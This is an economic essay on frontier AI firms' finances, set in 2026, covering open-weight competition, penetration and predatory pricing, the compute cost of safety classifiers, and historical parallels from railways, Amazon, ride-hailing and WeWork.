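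Cheaper alternatives limit what any winner could charge. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. The best ones, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed models by some months. Once an open-weight model can do a task, a leading firm can't charge much more for it than the cost of running that model, unless customers also want the firm's support or connections to their other software. Garfinkle thinks AI could become a commodity, a product so similar from every supplier that buyers care only about the price.

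That had not happened to Anthropic by the middle of 2026. Serving paying customers cost it $88 per $100 of revenue in the first half of 2025 and only about $14.60 a year later. Some analysts whom Parekh cites count more of its costs and put its margin in the low 60s, which is still high. In a commodity market, competition would have forced Anthropic to pass most of the savings on to customers. Anthropic still made an operating loss of about $4 per $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, because research took most of the money. So competition hasn't yet driven prices down to the cost of running the models, but it has forced Anthropic to keep spending its margin on better models.

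### AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to expect a single winner is that a leading model could help its owner build the next one. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Mowshowitz thinks the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI with less and less human help, and reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In the investor video, Brown expects Claude to eventually find compute multipliers entirely by itself, at an increasing rate. Another co-founder, Jack Clark, sees a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic and its co-founders gain if investors believe this, but the firm's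 growing use of AI in its own work gives the idea some support.

Faster research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one firm is three months ahead of another, and AI then makes research at both firms ten times as fast. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in thirty, so its model could be far better than anything the follower can sell. The follower will match that model three months later. Whether the leader wins for good depends on what it can do in that time, such as signing long contracts or using its better model to extend its lead.

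But rivals can use the same method. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart described by Willison. If every firm has such tools, none gains a special advantage from them, though a firm that gave them up would fall behind. Firms also need chips to run their experiments, and AI researchers cannot replace those chips.

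A leading firm can try to keep the benefit for itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced safeguards that made the model less useful to outsiders for developing frontier AI, and it did not tell users when the safeguards applied. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research. Anthropic backed down after widespread protest from researchers, but its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company said the safeguards were meant to avoid speeding up less responsible developers. The safeguards would also have protected its lead, and a firm that cared only about profit might have done the same.

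The changes of leader in 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that scale, experience, user data and switching costs have not yet produced a single winner. They are much weaker evidence about whether self-improving AI would produce one, because people still directed most of the research in those years. An investor could therefore think a shared market is the most likely outcome and still place a high value on finishing first. With the figures in the table above, a four-in-five chance of a shared market and a one-in-five chance of a winner-take-all market give finishing first an expected value of $740 billion, more than twice the $300 billion it would be worth if a shared market were certain.

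## Pricing below cost to win a market

A firm that wants to win a market can spend its investors' money on low prices as well as on larger models. In penetration pricing, the firm accepts a loss on new customers because it expects them to be worth more later, which can work even if several firms survive. Predatory pricing fails unless a rival gives up, because the firm is accepting losses to drive rivals out and then raise prices.

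### Low prices for customers who will stay

Penetration pricing makes sense when customers buy repeatedly and switching suppliers is difficult or expensive. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) explains that sellers have power over such customers once they sign up, so they compete fiercely for them beforehand.

The simplest version covers two years. Suppose it costs $200 a year to serve a customer, and moving to another supplier would cost the customer $100 in time and trouble. In the second year rivals offer the service at cost, so the current supplier can charge just under $300, keep the customer and make $100. In the first year no supplier has that advantage, and firms cut their prices until they expect no profit over the two years together:

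first-year price = yearly cost − (chance that the customer stays × second-year margin) ÷ (1 + investors' required return)

If 80 percent of customers still want the service in the second year and investors require a 20 percent annual return, the later margin is worth about $67 today. The first-year price therefore falls to $133, a third below the $200 cost. Less patient investors would mean a higher price, $147 if they required a 50 percent return and the full $200 if they refused to wait at all.

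Customers don't necessarily lose from this. In the example, a customer who pays $133 and expects to pay $300 later faces the same total in today's money as one who pays cost every year. Klemperer notes that in most models customers fare worse and switching costs raise firms' profits, although there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

When a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, cutting that price to attract new customers also reduces what it earns from existing ones. Firms with more existing customers lose more this way, so large firms tend to charge more, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter. Rapid growth encourages lower prices, because the customers still to be won matter more than those a firm already has.

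The later profit can also come from greater use instead of a higher price. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September 2026, according to Rijo, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, a firm can easily recover a small loss on a new customer if it makes a profit on the additional use.

A low price can also pay for itself by reducing later costs. If experience again cuts costs by 20 percent with each doubling of output, and the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 8,000th costs $51. A firm that charges $70 throughout loses $30 on the 1,000th unit but makes $19 on the 8,000th. The true cost of an early unit is what the firm pays to make it, minus the savings it brings on later units. This works only if rivals don't soon learn the same methods, because otherwise the firm has paid for savings that they get too.

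### Driving a rival out

Suppose a price war costs a firm an amount L each year for two years, compared with competing normally. If the rival then leaves, the firm earns an extra M each year for four years, until a new competitor arrives. Let q be the chance that the rival leaves, and d today's value of a dollar received in a year. The price war pays only if

L × (d + d²) < q × M × (d³ + d⁴ + d⁵ + d⁶)

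This is the condition for recoupment, which means earning back early losses through higher prices later. Suppose L and M are both $1 billion and q is 60 percent. For investors who require a 5 percent annual return, the losses have a present value of $1.86 billion and the expected gains $1.93 billion, so the price war is barely profitable. At a required return of 20 percent, the losses have a present value of $1.53 billion and the expected gains only $1.08 billion. Predatory pricing therefore better suits patient investors.

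Many economists doubted that pricing below cost would be profitable. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) traces the sceptical argument to John McGee's 1958 study of Standard Oil. McGee pointed out that a firm with three-quarters of the market sells three times as much as its rivals combined, so if their costs are equal, it also loses three times as much. Rivals can close temporarily and return when prices rise, and high prices attract new firms. The dominant firm could instead buy its rivals and earn monopoly profits at once.

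In 1971, Roland Koller searched court records for predatory pricing. Out of 123 federal cases, he studied 26 in which the plaintiff had won and the trial had produced enough evidence. He found attempted predation in seven of them and success in four, only one of which eliminated a rival outright. But the records may understate the problem, as Koller acknowledged, because firms that merge or collude after a price war have no reason to sue, and because the law deters predation.

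Some of McGee's objections are weaker for frontier AI firms. A refinery can close for a year and reopen, but an AI firm that did so would lose researchers, keep paying for compute and return with an outdated model. A rival worth a trillion dollars is also hard to buy. New competition is the more serious obstacle to pricing below cost, because open-weight models would still limit what a surviving firm could charge.

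In 1966, the economist Lester Telser described how a firm with a "long purse" could outlast an equally efficient rival that had less money. The usual objection is that a sound rival should be able to raise money, and that the richer firm, knowing this, would not start a price war it could not win. Having more money therefore matters only if something stops outsiders from financing the rival.

Later economists argued that predatory pricing can work when rivals and their backers lack information. A firm may cut its price to make others think it has found a cheaper way to produce. It may undercut one small rival to deter others, or cut prices where a newcomer is testing a product so that the newcomer can't learn how much customers want it. Wansley and Weinstein report that most economists now accept that predatory pricing can be rational, though there are few proven examples.

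AI firms could plausibly misjudge a rival's costs, because costs in the industry change quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that the cost of running a model depends heavily on how many requests the provider can process together. If a firm cuts its price without better hardware or fuller use of its chips, the cut reduces its margin. A rival that sees only the price cannot tell whether greater efficiency or a subsidy from investors made it possible.

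### How impatient investors invite a price war

In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) show how investors can make predation profitable. Investors cannot fully observe why a firm did badly, so they threaten to stop funding it after poor results. This threat motivates managers to perform well, but it also gives a rival a reason to cause poor results.

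Suppose a rival can spend $100 million on a price cut that raises a firm's chance of a poor year from 30 to 70 percent. The rival would gain $500 million if the firm loses its funding and closes.

| How often investors stop funding after a poor year | Increase in the firm's chance of closing | Rival's expected gain | Rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 points | $200 million | $100 million |
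| Half the time | 20 points | $100 million | $100 million |
| One time in four | 10 points | $50 million | $100 million |

The price cut is profitable only if investors stop funding the firm more than half the time. Patient investors can therefore deter it, even though the price cut would hurt the firm just as much. But managers who expect more money after a poor year have less reason to avoid one. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances this risk against the risk of inviting a price cut.

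The rival must also believe that investors will be patient. Investors who have promised to keep funding a company may change their minds after a bad year, so money already in the bank is more convincing. Wansley and Weinstein describe a case from Sacramento in the 1980s, where a well-funded newcomer had built a cable television network and begun to sell subscriptions. The established company cut its prices drastically, the newcomer's backers refused to provide more money, and the newcomer left the market.

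OpenAI's need for new money would make it more vulnerable than Anthropic to such a strategy. If Anthropic cut all its prices by 20 percent and sold no more than before, it would lose $3.4 billion a quarter, which over a year would use up about 6 percent of its cash. If OpenAI matched the cut, it would lose less, as McGee would have predicted, at $2 billion a quarter. But over a year that would use up $8 billion, two-fifths of the funding round that OpenAI was struggling to close in December 2026. There is no sign that Anthropic plans this, and it has a good reason not to, since lower prices would increase demand when it was already renting expensive short-term compute.

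When a firm's revenue falls short, investors can't easily tell whether the cause is a safety delay, a rival's price cuts or bad management. If they stop funding after one poor quarter, safety delays become dangerous for the firm, and a rival could increase the danger by cutting prices while the firm has no new model to sell. Patient investors protect a firm that pauses, which supports the slack hypothesis. But if every firm has patient investors, a price war may drive none of them out and leave them all with thin margins for years.

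### Early investors can profit without recoupment

Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture capital has made predatory pricing more attractive. In what they call venture predation, investors fund a startup so it can sell below cost and take customers from its rivals. Once the startup dominates its market, the early investors, and often the founders, sell their shares to people who expect it to recoup the losses. The early investors' profit depends on the share price when they sell, so they keep it even if the startup never recoups its losses. The venture firm Benchmark made $5.8 billion on an $11 million investment in the ride-hailing company Uber, according to Wansley and Weinstein, although Uber was still losing billions when it went public.

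Later buyers, however, are often professional investors who can examine a company's accounts and refuse to overpay. If they expect the company to fail to recoup its losses, they will offer little, and the early investors' profit will disappear. Venture predation therefore works only if the buyers are too optimistic or the company has a real chance of recouping its losses. In the second case, it is ordinary predatory pricing with a change of owners before the losses are recouped.

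Intent is also hard to establish, because a startup that expects its customers to stay or its costs to fall would charge low prices too, and its early accounts would look much like those of a startup trying to drive out rivals. Customers also benefit from the low prices while they last. Wansley and Weinstein reply that even without recoupment, the strategy can eliminate rivals that would have developed better products, mislead people who make plans based on artificial prices, and waste capital.

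The thesis fits frontier AI firms only partly. Wansley and Weinstein say that Uber never developed a better product or lower costs, whereas AI firms have won customers largely with better models. Anthropic itself sold nearly all the shares in its November offering, so its early investors did not use it to exit, though they may sell later. The listing also ended some of the secrecy that helps a venture predator, because rivals and their lenders can now read Anthropic's accounts, but OpenAI's remain private.

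An investor in a company developing dangerous technology who sells in 2027 loses nothing from an accident in 2029, unless the buyers foresee the danger and pay less for the shares.

### When a low price is illegal

American courts needed a way to tell predatory pricing from ordinary competition. In 1975 the legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed comparing a firm's price with the cost of producing one more unit. Because that cost is hard to measure, they suggested using average variable cost instead, which is the total of all costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units. Courts would presume that a price below this average was unlawful and allow a price above it. For an AI firm, variable cost includes the chips and electricity used to answer customers' requests. It excludes the money already spent on training, which does not rise with the number of requests.

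The US Supreme Court made such cases much harder to win in *Brooke Group* (1993). A plaintiff must show that the seller priced below an appropriate measure of its cost, which the Court did not specify, and had a reasonable prospect or dangerous probability of recouping its losses. Wansley and Weinstein cite a count of zero successful plaintiffs in the federal courts over the next six years. They would prefer to abolish the recoupment requirement. Failing that, they would let plaintiffs satisfy it by proving that investors bought shares because they expected the seller to recoup its losses.

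European law on predatory pricing applies only to firms that dominate a market, but it is stricter with them. Since the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, European courts have presumed that a dominant firm's price is abusive if it is below average variable cost. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is also unlawful if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In the *France Télécom* case of 2009, the EU's highest court confirmed that the European Commission need not prove that the firm could recoup its losses.

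An AI firm whose prices covered the cost of running its models but not the cost of training them would probably be within the law in the United States. In Europe its pricing could be illegal, but only if the firm was dominant and the Commission found that it planned to eliminate a rival. Dominance would be hard to prove after the changes of leader in 2025 and 2026, so neither legal system currently does much to restrain low prices subsidized by investors.

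### Whether AI firms sell below cost

The same prices can look profitable or heavily loss-making, depending on which costs are counted. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's revenue and costs from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. The table uses the more precise figures in the paper's notes, in billions of dollars.

| | Amount | What remains |
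|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Running the models | −4.3 | 1.8 |
| Staff, marketing and administration, without research | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Research and development in the four months before release | −5.0 | −5.1 |

OpenAI kept about 30 percent of its revenue after paying to run the models, so its prices as a whole were not below variable cost. It roughly broke even after other operating expenses and made a large loss after research spending. The loss is the least certain of these results because some of that research will also help later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 began more than four months before its release.

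The average also combines paying and free users, whose finances differ greatly. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on running models for paying users and about $4 billion on free users. Its revenue that year was $13.1 billion, so paying users as a group covered their running costs nearly three times over. The free service is clearly priced below cost, and this looks like penetration pricing, since some free users may later subscribe or see advertisements.

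Anthropic moved from heavy losses to near break-even within a year. In 2025 it spent $2.7 billion running its models and $4.1 billion training them, according to figures that the research group Epoch AI compiled from press reports. Its revenue of $4.5 billion covered the cost of running the models but fell $2.3 billion short of the two costs combined. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was about twice its total spending on compute, as Tully reported. In the third quarter, revenue fell to 1.72 times compute spending, according to Sacra, which stresses that this spending covers more than serving customers. Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion that quarter without a $2.0 billion charge for matching staff donations. Its prices in 2026 were therefore not predatory by the usual tests.

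Courts treat training as a past cost, but an AI firm may have to keep training new models to keep its customers. Azhar (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. A firm that stopped training would soon lose much of its revenue, so over a few years training is more like a recurring expense than a one-time investment. A firm whose prices cover only its running costs therefore needs investors to keep paying for the next model.

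This is why it matters whether a low price brings in customers who stay. The newsletter Understanding AI contrasts Amazon with MoviePass. Amazon generally sold goods for more than it paid for them, even while it made losses, so more customers would have helped it cover its other costs. MoviePass bought cinema tickets for more than its subscribers paid, so more customers made its losses worse. Paid AI services as a whole resemble Amazon in this respect, although some individual subscriptions do not.

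A subscription charges the same fee however much the customer uses it. A $20 monthly plan might attract typical users who cost $6 to serve and heavy users who cost $60. If one user in ten is heavy, the average cost is $11.40 and the plan makes money. If one in four is heavy, the average cost rises to $19.50, leaving a margin of $0.50. AI agents that work for hours can turn typical users into heavy ones, so a plan that was profitable can end up priced below cost even if its price never changes.

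Usage prices avoid this problem because customers pay per token, a small unit of text. They can still be too low for some requests, since a model needs more memory to process a long text. A reader commenting on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* estimated that a provider might need to charge $10 to $25 per million output tokens to avoid losing money on requests a million tokens long. Another reader noted that the Chinese firm DeepSeek had temporarily cut the price of one model by 75 percent, from $3.48 to $0.87. These figures come from informal comments about different models, and the discounted price might still cover the cost of short requests.

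It is doubtful that AI firms can recoup their losses. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) expects public shareholders to demand higher margins, and says customers will have to spend more in total for investors to earn a return. But businesses are already resisting higher spending. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one executive calls the risk of customers moving to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue in 2026 suggests that firms are more likely to recoup their losses through greater use than through higher prices, but greater use requires them to keep buying compute and improving their models.

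### Low prices and the cost of safeguards

A firm that sells below cost has no margin to pay for safety, so every dollar it spends on safety adds to the loss that investors must cover. Even if investors agree to cover it, safety work competes with discounts and the next training run for the same money.

Safeguards that use compute on every request are harder to afford than a research team, because their cost grows with sales. Some firms run additional models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reported that one such system added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, though Anthropic later developed versions that need much less compute.

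On the GPT-5 figures, an overhead of that size would have cost OpenAI about $17 of every $100 in revenue. Its margin over running costs would have fallen from $30 to $13, leaving less than half as much for salaries and research. Anthropic spent only $14.60 per $100 of revenue on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so the same safeguard would have cost it about $3.50, which its higher margin could have absorbed easily.

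The burden of safety spending is heaviest when a firm has to match a rival's price. Suppose both firms spend $8 to process a million tokens, and the rival charges $7. A firm that matches this price loses $1 per million tokens. If it also runs a safeguard that costs $1 per million tokens, it loses $2, and a fixed sum from investors lasts half as long. It could charge $8 and keep its loss at $1, but only if enough customers would pay more for a safer service.

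When chips are scarce, a firm may struggle to run a safeguard even if its investors are willing to pay for it. With a 23.7 percent overhead, the same chips can process about 19 percent fewer requests, so the firm must turn customers away, take chips from research or rent more at short notice. Free users' requests also need checking but bring in no revenue, which gives a firm short of compute a reason to weaken the checks on its free service or offer free access to fewer people.

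## Earlier industries that grew on losses, and how they consolidated

Investors funded prolonged losses at American railways, Amazon, ride-hailing companies and the office landlord WeWork, which all expanded faster than their own earnings allowed. Most of these cases are old enough that the outcome is known. They show which companies survived once money became scarce, and whether the survivors then took more care.

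### American railways

Shareholders paid for the earliest American railways, but by the end of the Civil War in 1865 most of the capital came from bonds, according to *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* (Lubben, 2004). British investors may at times have held as much as a quarter of it. Towns and states contributed land, money and tax exemptions. The network grew from about 35,000 miles of track then to almost 195,000 in 1900, although from the 1880s new lines mostly duplicated old ones.

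Nobody kept a running total of the losses, but freight rates show how fierce the competition was. *Railroad Reorganization* (Daggett, 1908) records that the rate for 100 pounds of grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents in December 1873 to 30 cents in March 1875. After a truce, it fell again from 45 cents to 20 cents in about two months of 1876. During a rate war, a railway might carry freight for less than the extra cost of hauling it, hoping to outlast a rival less able to bear the loss.

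The railways were fragile because they had to pay interest and rent however little freight they carried. In 1892 the Erie Railroad spent $66.46 of every $100 it received on running the railway and $31.85 on these fixed charges, which left less than $2. Daggett compares seven railway systems that failed in the following years with seven that did not. Fixed charges in 1892 averaged about $31 per $100 of income for the systems that failed and $21 for the survivors, although the survivors spent more on running their trains.

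A depression that began in 1893 ended the expansion. By June 1894 it had bankrupted 126 railways with $2.5 billion of capital, a quarter of the industry's total. Courts appointed receivers to keep the trains running while creditors negotiated, and bondholders had to give up part of what the railways owed them. Bankers such as J.P. Morgan arranged many of the settlements and often kept control of the railways afterwards. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track and 85 percent of the earnings, according to *Consolidations*, a short history of the period.

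Consolidation made the railways more profitable but did not make them secure. The industry's income after operating expenses rose from $605 million in 1899 to $1,046 million in 1906. Lubben finds that large railways that had gone through receivership before the First World War were more than two and a half times as likely as other large railways to fail after it. Morgan's involvement made little difference to that risk.

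Customers gained from the competition while it lasted. Average freight rates on two Pacific railways fell by about two-thirds between 1870 and 1885, according to figures from the Spatial History Project. Rates then rose as the industry consolidated, and Ripley's *Railroads* (1912) lists both the higher rates and the consolidation among the causes of public unrest around 1899. Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the federal regulator set maximum rates (Theodore Roosevelt Center).

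Railway work was extremely dangerous. Workers stepped between cars to join them by hand with a pin, and brakemen walked along the tops of moving freight cars to slow the train. In 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). The railways generally opposed safety laws on grounds of cost and efficiency. Accidents cost them little. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, a worker's death usually cost a railway perhaps $200, because courts rejected most claims.

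By 1888 railways could buy air brakes that worked on long freight trains and couplers that joined cars automatically. They began installing both, partly because the equipment also raised productivity. In March 1893 the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which made the equipment compulsory from 1898. The regulator later extended the deadline to August 1900. The table uses McDonald's figures for accidents while coupling and uncoupling cars.

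| Year | State of the industry | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Depression begins | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 |
| 1897 | Many railways bankrupt or just reorganized | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 |
| 1902 | Profits recovering | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 |
| 1907 | Consolidated, near peak traffic | 272 | 4,062 | 0.86 |

The death rate fell by almost half while the railway industry was in its worst financial state, and rose again in its most prosperous years. Deaths dropped from 310 to 181 in the year after 1893, faster than railways could have replaced their equipment, so the fall in traffic must have helped. Better reporting may explain some of the later rise.

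But the new equipment dealt with only some of the dangers. Trainmen's deaths from causes other than coupling and braking appear, from Aldrich's figures, to have risen from 2.8 per thousand in 1895 to 4.5 in 1901, as profits were returning. Fatality rates for railway workers as a whole began to fall steadily only after 1910. By then a 1908 law had limited the defences railways could use in court, and a worker's death cost them about $2,000.

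Frontier AI firms resemble the railways most in their fixed commitments. Anthropic's contracts require payments in the year after September 2026 that slightly exceed its annualized third-quarter revenue. This comparison exaggerates the burden, because the contracts cover compute for serving customers as well as for research, and Anthropic has far more cash than the Erie Railroad ever had. Still, the railways that survived were the ones with fewer unavoidable payments, and AI firms have been committing to more of them.

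Bankruptcy also left the tracks in place, and a railway with less interest to pay could keep competing. An AI firm's chips and model weights would likewise survive its failure, and a buyer could use them without hiring the old firm's safety team.

### Amazon

Amazon raised $8 million from venture investors in 1996 and sold shares to the public a year later, but bondholders supplied most of the money for its largest losses. They lent it $1.25 billion in 1999 and nearly $700 million more in early 2000, weeks before technology shares crashed. According to its annual reports, Amazon lost $3.0 billion before its first profitable year, 2003.

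After the dot-com crash, Amazon could no longer keep losing money. Its shares had fallen by more than 90 percent, and analysts questioned whether its cash would last. In January 2001 it announced 1,300 job cuts, and a year later it reported its first quarterly profit. Investors then accepted very thin profits for another decade, but this differed from tolerating the earlier losses because Amazon was now paying for its growth mostly with cash from its own customers.

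That cash let Amazon fight a price war with Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com. According to Brad Stone's *The Everything Store* (2013), Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30 percent after Quidsi's founders turned down its approach. Quidsi calculated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on nappies in three months. Quidsi had raised only about half that sum from investors since its founding, and it struggled to raise more as its growth slowed. It sold itself to Amazon in 2010 for about $545 million. The episode closely matches the mechanism in Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, in which a rival's price cut works by frightening a firm's backers.

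Amazon's spending did not win it much of a monopoly. Walmart, Target and others went on selling nappies, and in 2017 Amazon closed Quidsi, saying it could not make the business profitable. Amazon's large profits came instead from its cloud division, which rents out computers and earned about three-quarters of the company's operating profit in 2016.

Amazon's safety problems continued for years after it became profitable and could afford better checks. In 2019, when the company earned more than $11 billion, the *Wall Street Journal* found over 4,000 items on Amazon's site that regulators had declared unsafe or banned, or that had misleading labels. Amazon removed or changed many of the listings after the newspaper asked about them. In 2024, the US product safety regulator ruled that Amazon was legally responsible for recalling hazardous goods that other sellers shipped through its warehouses.

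Google is now the AI developer most like Amazon in 2010, since it too can subsidize one business with the profits of another. The potential harm from AI is quite different from that of a dangerous toy, which usually injures someone in the household that bought it. The seller can also recall the remaining toys.

### Ride-hailing

Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors before it went public in 2019, according to Wansley and Weinstein. It used the money to pay drivers more and charge passengers less than it could have on fare revenue alone. It had operating losses of about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018 and, according to its annual reports, another $19 billion from 2019 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic.

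Low prices quickly defeated the taxi companies, which often had to charge fares set by regulators. Lyft was harder to defeat because it had venture money too. Many drivers and passengers used both apps and could switch in seconds. Uber said in its prospectus that it would generally match its rivals' discounts even when it lost money on rides. It also predicted an adjusted profit margin of 25 percent once competition eased.

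In the United States, competition eased after a smaller rival, Sidecar, closed in 2015, but both Uber and Lyft remained. Public shareholders pressed both firms to stop losing money, and the average price of a ride rose 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021, although a shortage of drivers contributed. Uber made its first quarterly operating profit in 2023 and an operating profit of $2.8 billion in 2024, less than a tenth of its earlier losses.

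Competition had weakened Uber's caution at the start, as the race hypothesis predicts. Uber originally worked with professional drivers. When Sidecar and Lyft began to let people drive passengers in their own cars, Uber's managers asked San Francisco's regulators to stop them. The regulators did not, so Uber copied the practice. Although it had money, it gave up its stricter model because it expected to lose customers by keeping it.

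In 2014 Uber added a $1 "Safe Rides Fee" to American fares. Mike Isaac reports in *Super Pumped* (2019) that the fee brought in nearly half a billion dollars and that Uber never set the money aside for safety. In April 2018, while CNN was investigating sexual assaults by drivers, Uber announced yearly background checks on drivers and an emergency button. Uber lost $3 billion that year, so it did not wait until it was profitable to announce these measures.

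Uber was losing about $1 billion a year in China when it sold its business there to its larger rival, Didi, in August 2016 for a stake of about 18 percent in the combined company. Didi had itself come out of a 2015 merger that ended an earlier subsidy war. After buying Uber's business, Didi had about nine-tenths of the market but still lost money. Chinese passengers complained of higher fares and longer waits. The effect on prices is clearer in Singapore, where Uber sold its business to a rival in 2018 and the competition authority found that fares, net of discounts, rose by 10 to 15 percent.

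Didi was still careless about safety after it became dominant. In May 2018 a driver for its carpooling service, Hitch, killed a passenger in Zhengzhou. Didi suspended Hitch for a week and tightened its rules. In August another Hitch driver raped and killed a passenger near Wenzhou. Another woman had complained about that driver the day before, and Didi had not followed up in time. Didi then closed Hitch for more than a year, and its founders publicly blamed their pursuit of growth.

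Didi lost 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) in 2018, according to the prospectus it later filed in New York. Early in 2019 it announced that it would cut 15 percent of its staff but hire more people for safety work. It planned to spend 2 billion yuan on safety that year, or about 1.3 percent of its revenue. Didi could therefore find money for safety despite its losses once two deaths had put its business at risk. Investors who tolerated those losses helped fund the safety improvements, but they had also funded the growth of Hitch, its carpooling service, before those improvements were made.

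Didi is the most useful of these cases for testing the argument that a firm will invest in safety once it has beaten its rivals. It had almost no competition for nearly two years before the killings. Its managers still behaved as if growth came first, perhaps because investors had bought shares at a price that only continued growth could justify.

### WeWork

WeWork took long leases on offices, divided them up and rented them out by the month. The Japanese investor SoftBank and its funds committed more than $10 billion to the company by 2019. Wansley and Weinstein count WeWork among the startups that followed Uber's strategy. By the end of 2022, WeWork's accumulated losses had reached about $16 billion.

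Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019. In August it published a prospectus for a public offering, which let people outside the company examine its accounts for the first time. Investors were willing to pay so little for the shares that WeWork withdrew the offering at the end of September, with only weeks of cash left. SoftBank rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion. WeWork eventually listed in 2021, after the pandemic had emptied many of its offices, and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Its shareholders lost nearly everything, and it survived as a much smaller company.

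WeWork could not win a monopoly, because any landlord with a spare floor can rent out desks. IWG, the older firm that owns the Regus brand, outlasted it with less money. Tenants had enjoyed cheap space, and landlords bore part of the cost when WeWork abandoned leases. In October 2019, two weeks after its failed listing, WeWork closed about 2,300 office phone booths because some might contain too much formaldehyde. It did so even though it was nearly out of cash, and the hazard was one that tenants could smell and complain about.

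WeWork's prospectus listed $47.2 billion of future lease payments, about 15 times its annual revenue, but its customers had committed to pay only $4 billion. Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion are about 13 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its customers are even freer to leave. Their losses differ greatly, though. For every $100 of revenue, WeWork had an operating loss of $89 in the first half of 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lost about $3 and OpenAI lost $135.

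### How OpenAI's losses compare

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, about $13.5 billion, was larger than Uber's total operating loss in the five years before its listing. Early in 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $218 billion before turning cash-positive. That is nine times what Uber raised privately and about 70 times Amazon's early losses, or 40 times after adjusting for inflation.

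OpenAI is also a bigger business than those companies were. The next table shows each company's cumulative losses divided by its revenue in the last year of the period, with dollar amounts in billions.

| Company | Cumulative losses | Final year's revenue | Losses per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, to 2002 | 3.0 | 3.9 | $0.77 |
| Uber, 2014–2022 | 31.2 | 31.9 | $0.98 |
| WeWork, to 2022 | 16.2 | 3.2 | $5.06 |
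| OpenAI, 2025–2027 (forecast) | 93 | 105 | $0.89 |

On this measure OpenAI looks like Amazon and Uber just before they became profitable. But OpenAI expects to burn cash for at least two more years, and its row uses cash burn, which was much smaller than its net loss in 2025. The Amazon and WeWork rows use net losses, and the Uber row uses operating losses. If OpenAI's 2027 revenue reached only the $62 billion it had expected early in 2026, and costs stayed the same, its figure would be $2.19.

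### Profit, safety and people who are not customers

These histories offer little evidence that firms look after safety once they dominate their market and can afford to. Coupling railway cars became safer during a wave of bankruptcies, and Didi increased its safety spending while it was losing money and cutting jobs. Amazon left dangerous goods on sale when it was very profitable. Safety improvements usually followed a law, a newspaper investigation or a death that customers heard about. The main exception is the railways' early adoption of brakes and couplers, which also made freight trains cheaper to run.

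Four well-known cases cannot show how often this happens, because firms that quietly fixed a hazard before anyone died rarely appear in business histories. Patient investors may have helped some of those firms do it. The cases do show that profit is neither necessary nor sufficient for better safety.

The earlier industries also had people who could see the harm and had the power to respond, an advantage that frontier AI may lack. Railway workers formed unions and pressed Congress for the 1893 law, and the regulator's first accident statistics, published a few years earlier, had shown how many of them were dying. Didi's passengers could delete the app. Third parties harmed by an AI model, for example in a cyberattack or an epidemic, are not its customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

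Investors may hear little about such people either. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, says the modern prospectus developed in response to the railway manias, to tell investors what they could lose. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), he argues that the filing's long list of risks covers harm to the public mainly where it could cost Anthropic money. That leaves out losses that victims cannot recover in court, much as a railway once valued a dead brakeman at $200 in its accounts.

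The older industries also learned from accidents that killed a few people at a time. Congress took more than twenty years to act after a senator first called for an inquiry into railway deaths in 1871, and trains kept killing people in the meantime. A similar delay would do far more harm if the first serious AI accident were very large.

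## How the prize for winning changes the choice between speed and safety

A firm that can easily afford safety work may still skip it if the delay makes a rival more likely to win. Economists and philosophers have built several formal models of this choice, but they disagree about what makes firms race, and therefore about how much difference investors' patience could make.

### Giving up safety for a better chance of winning

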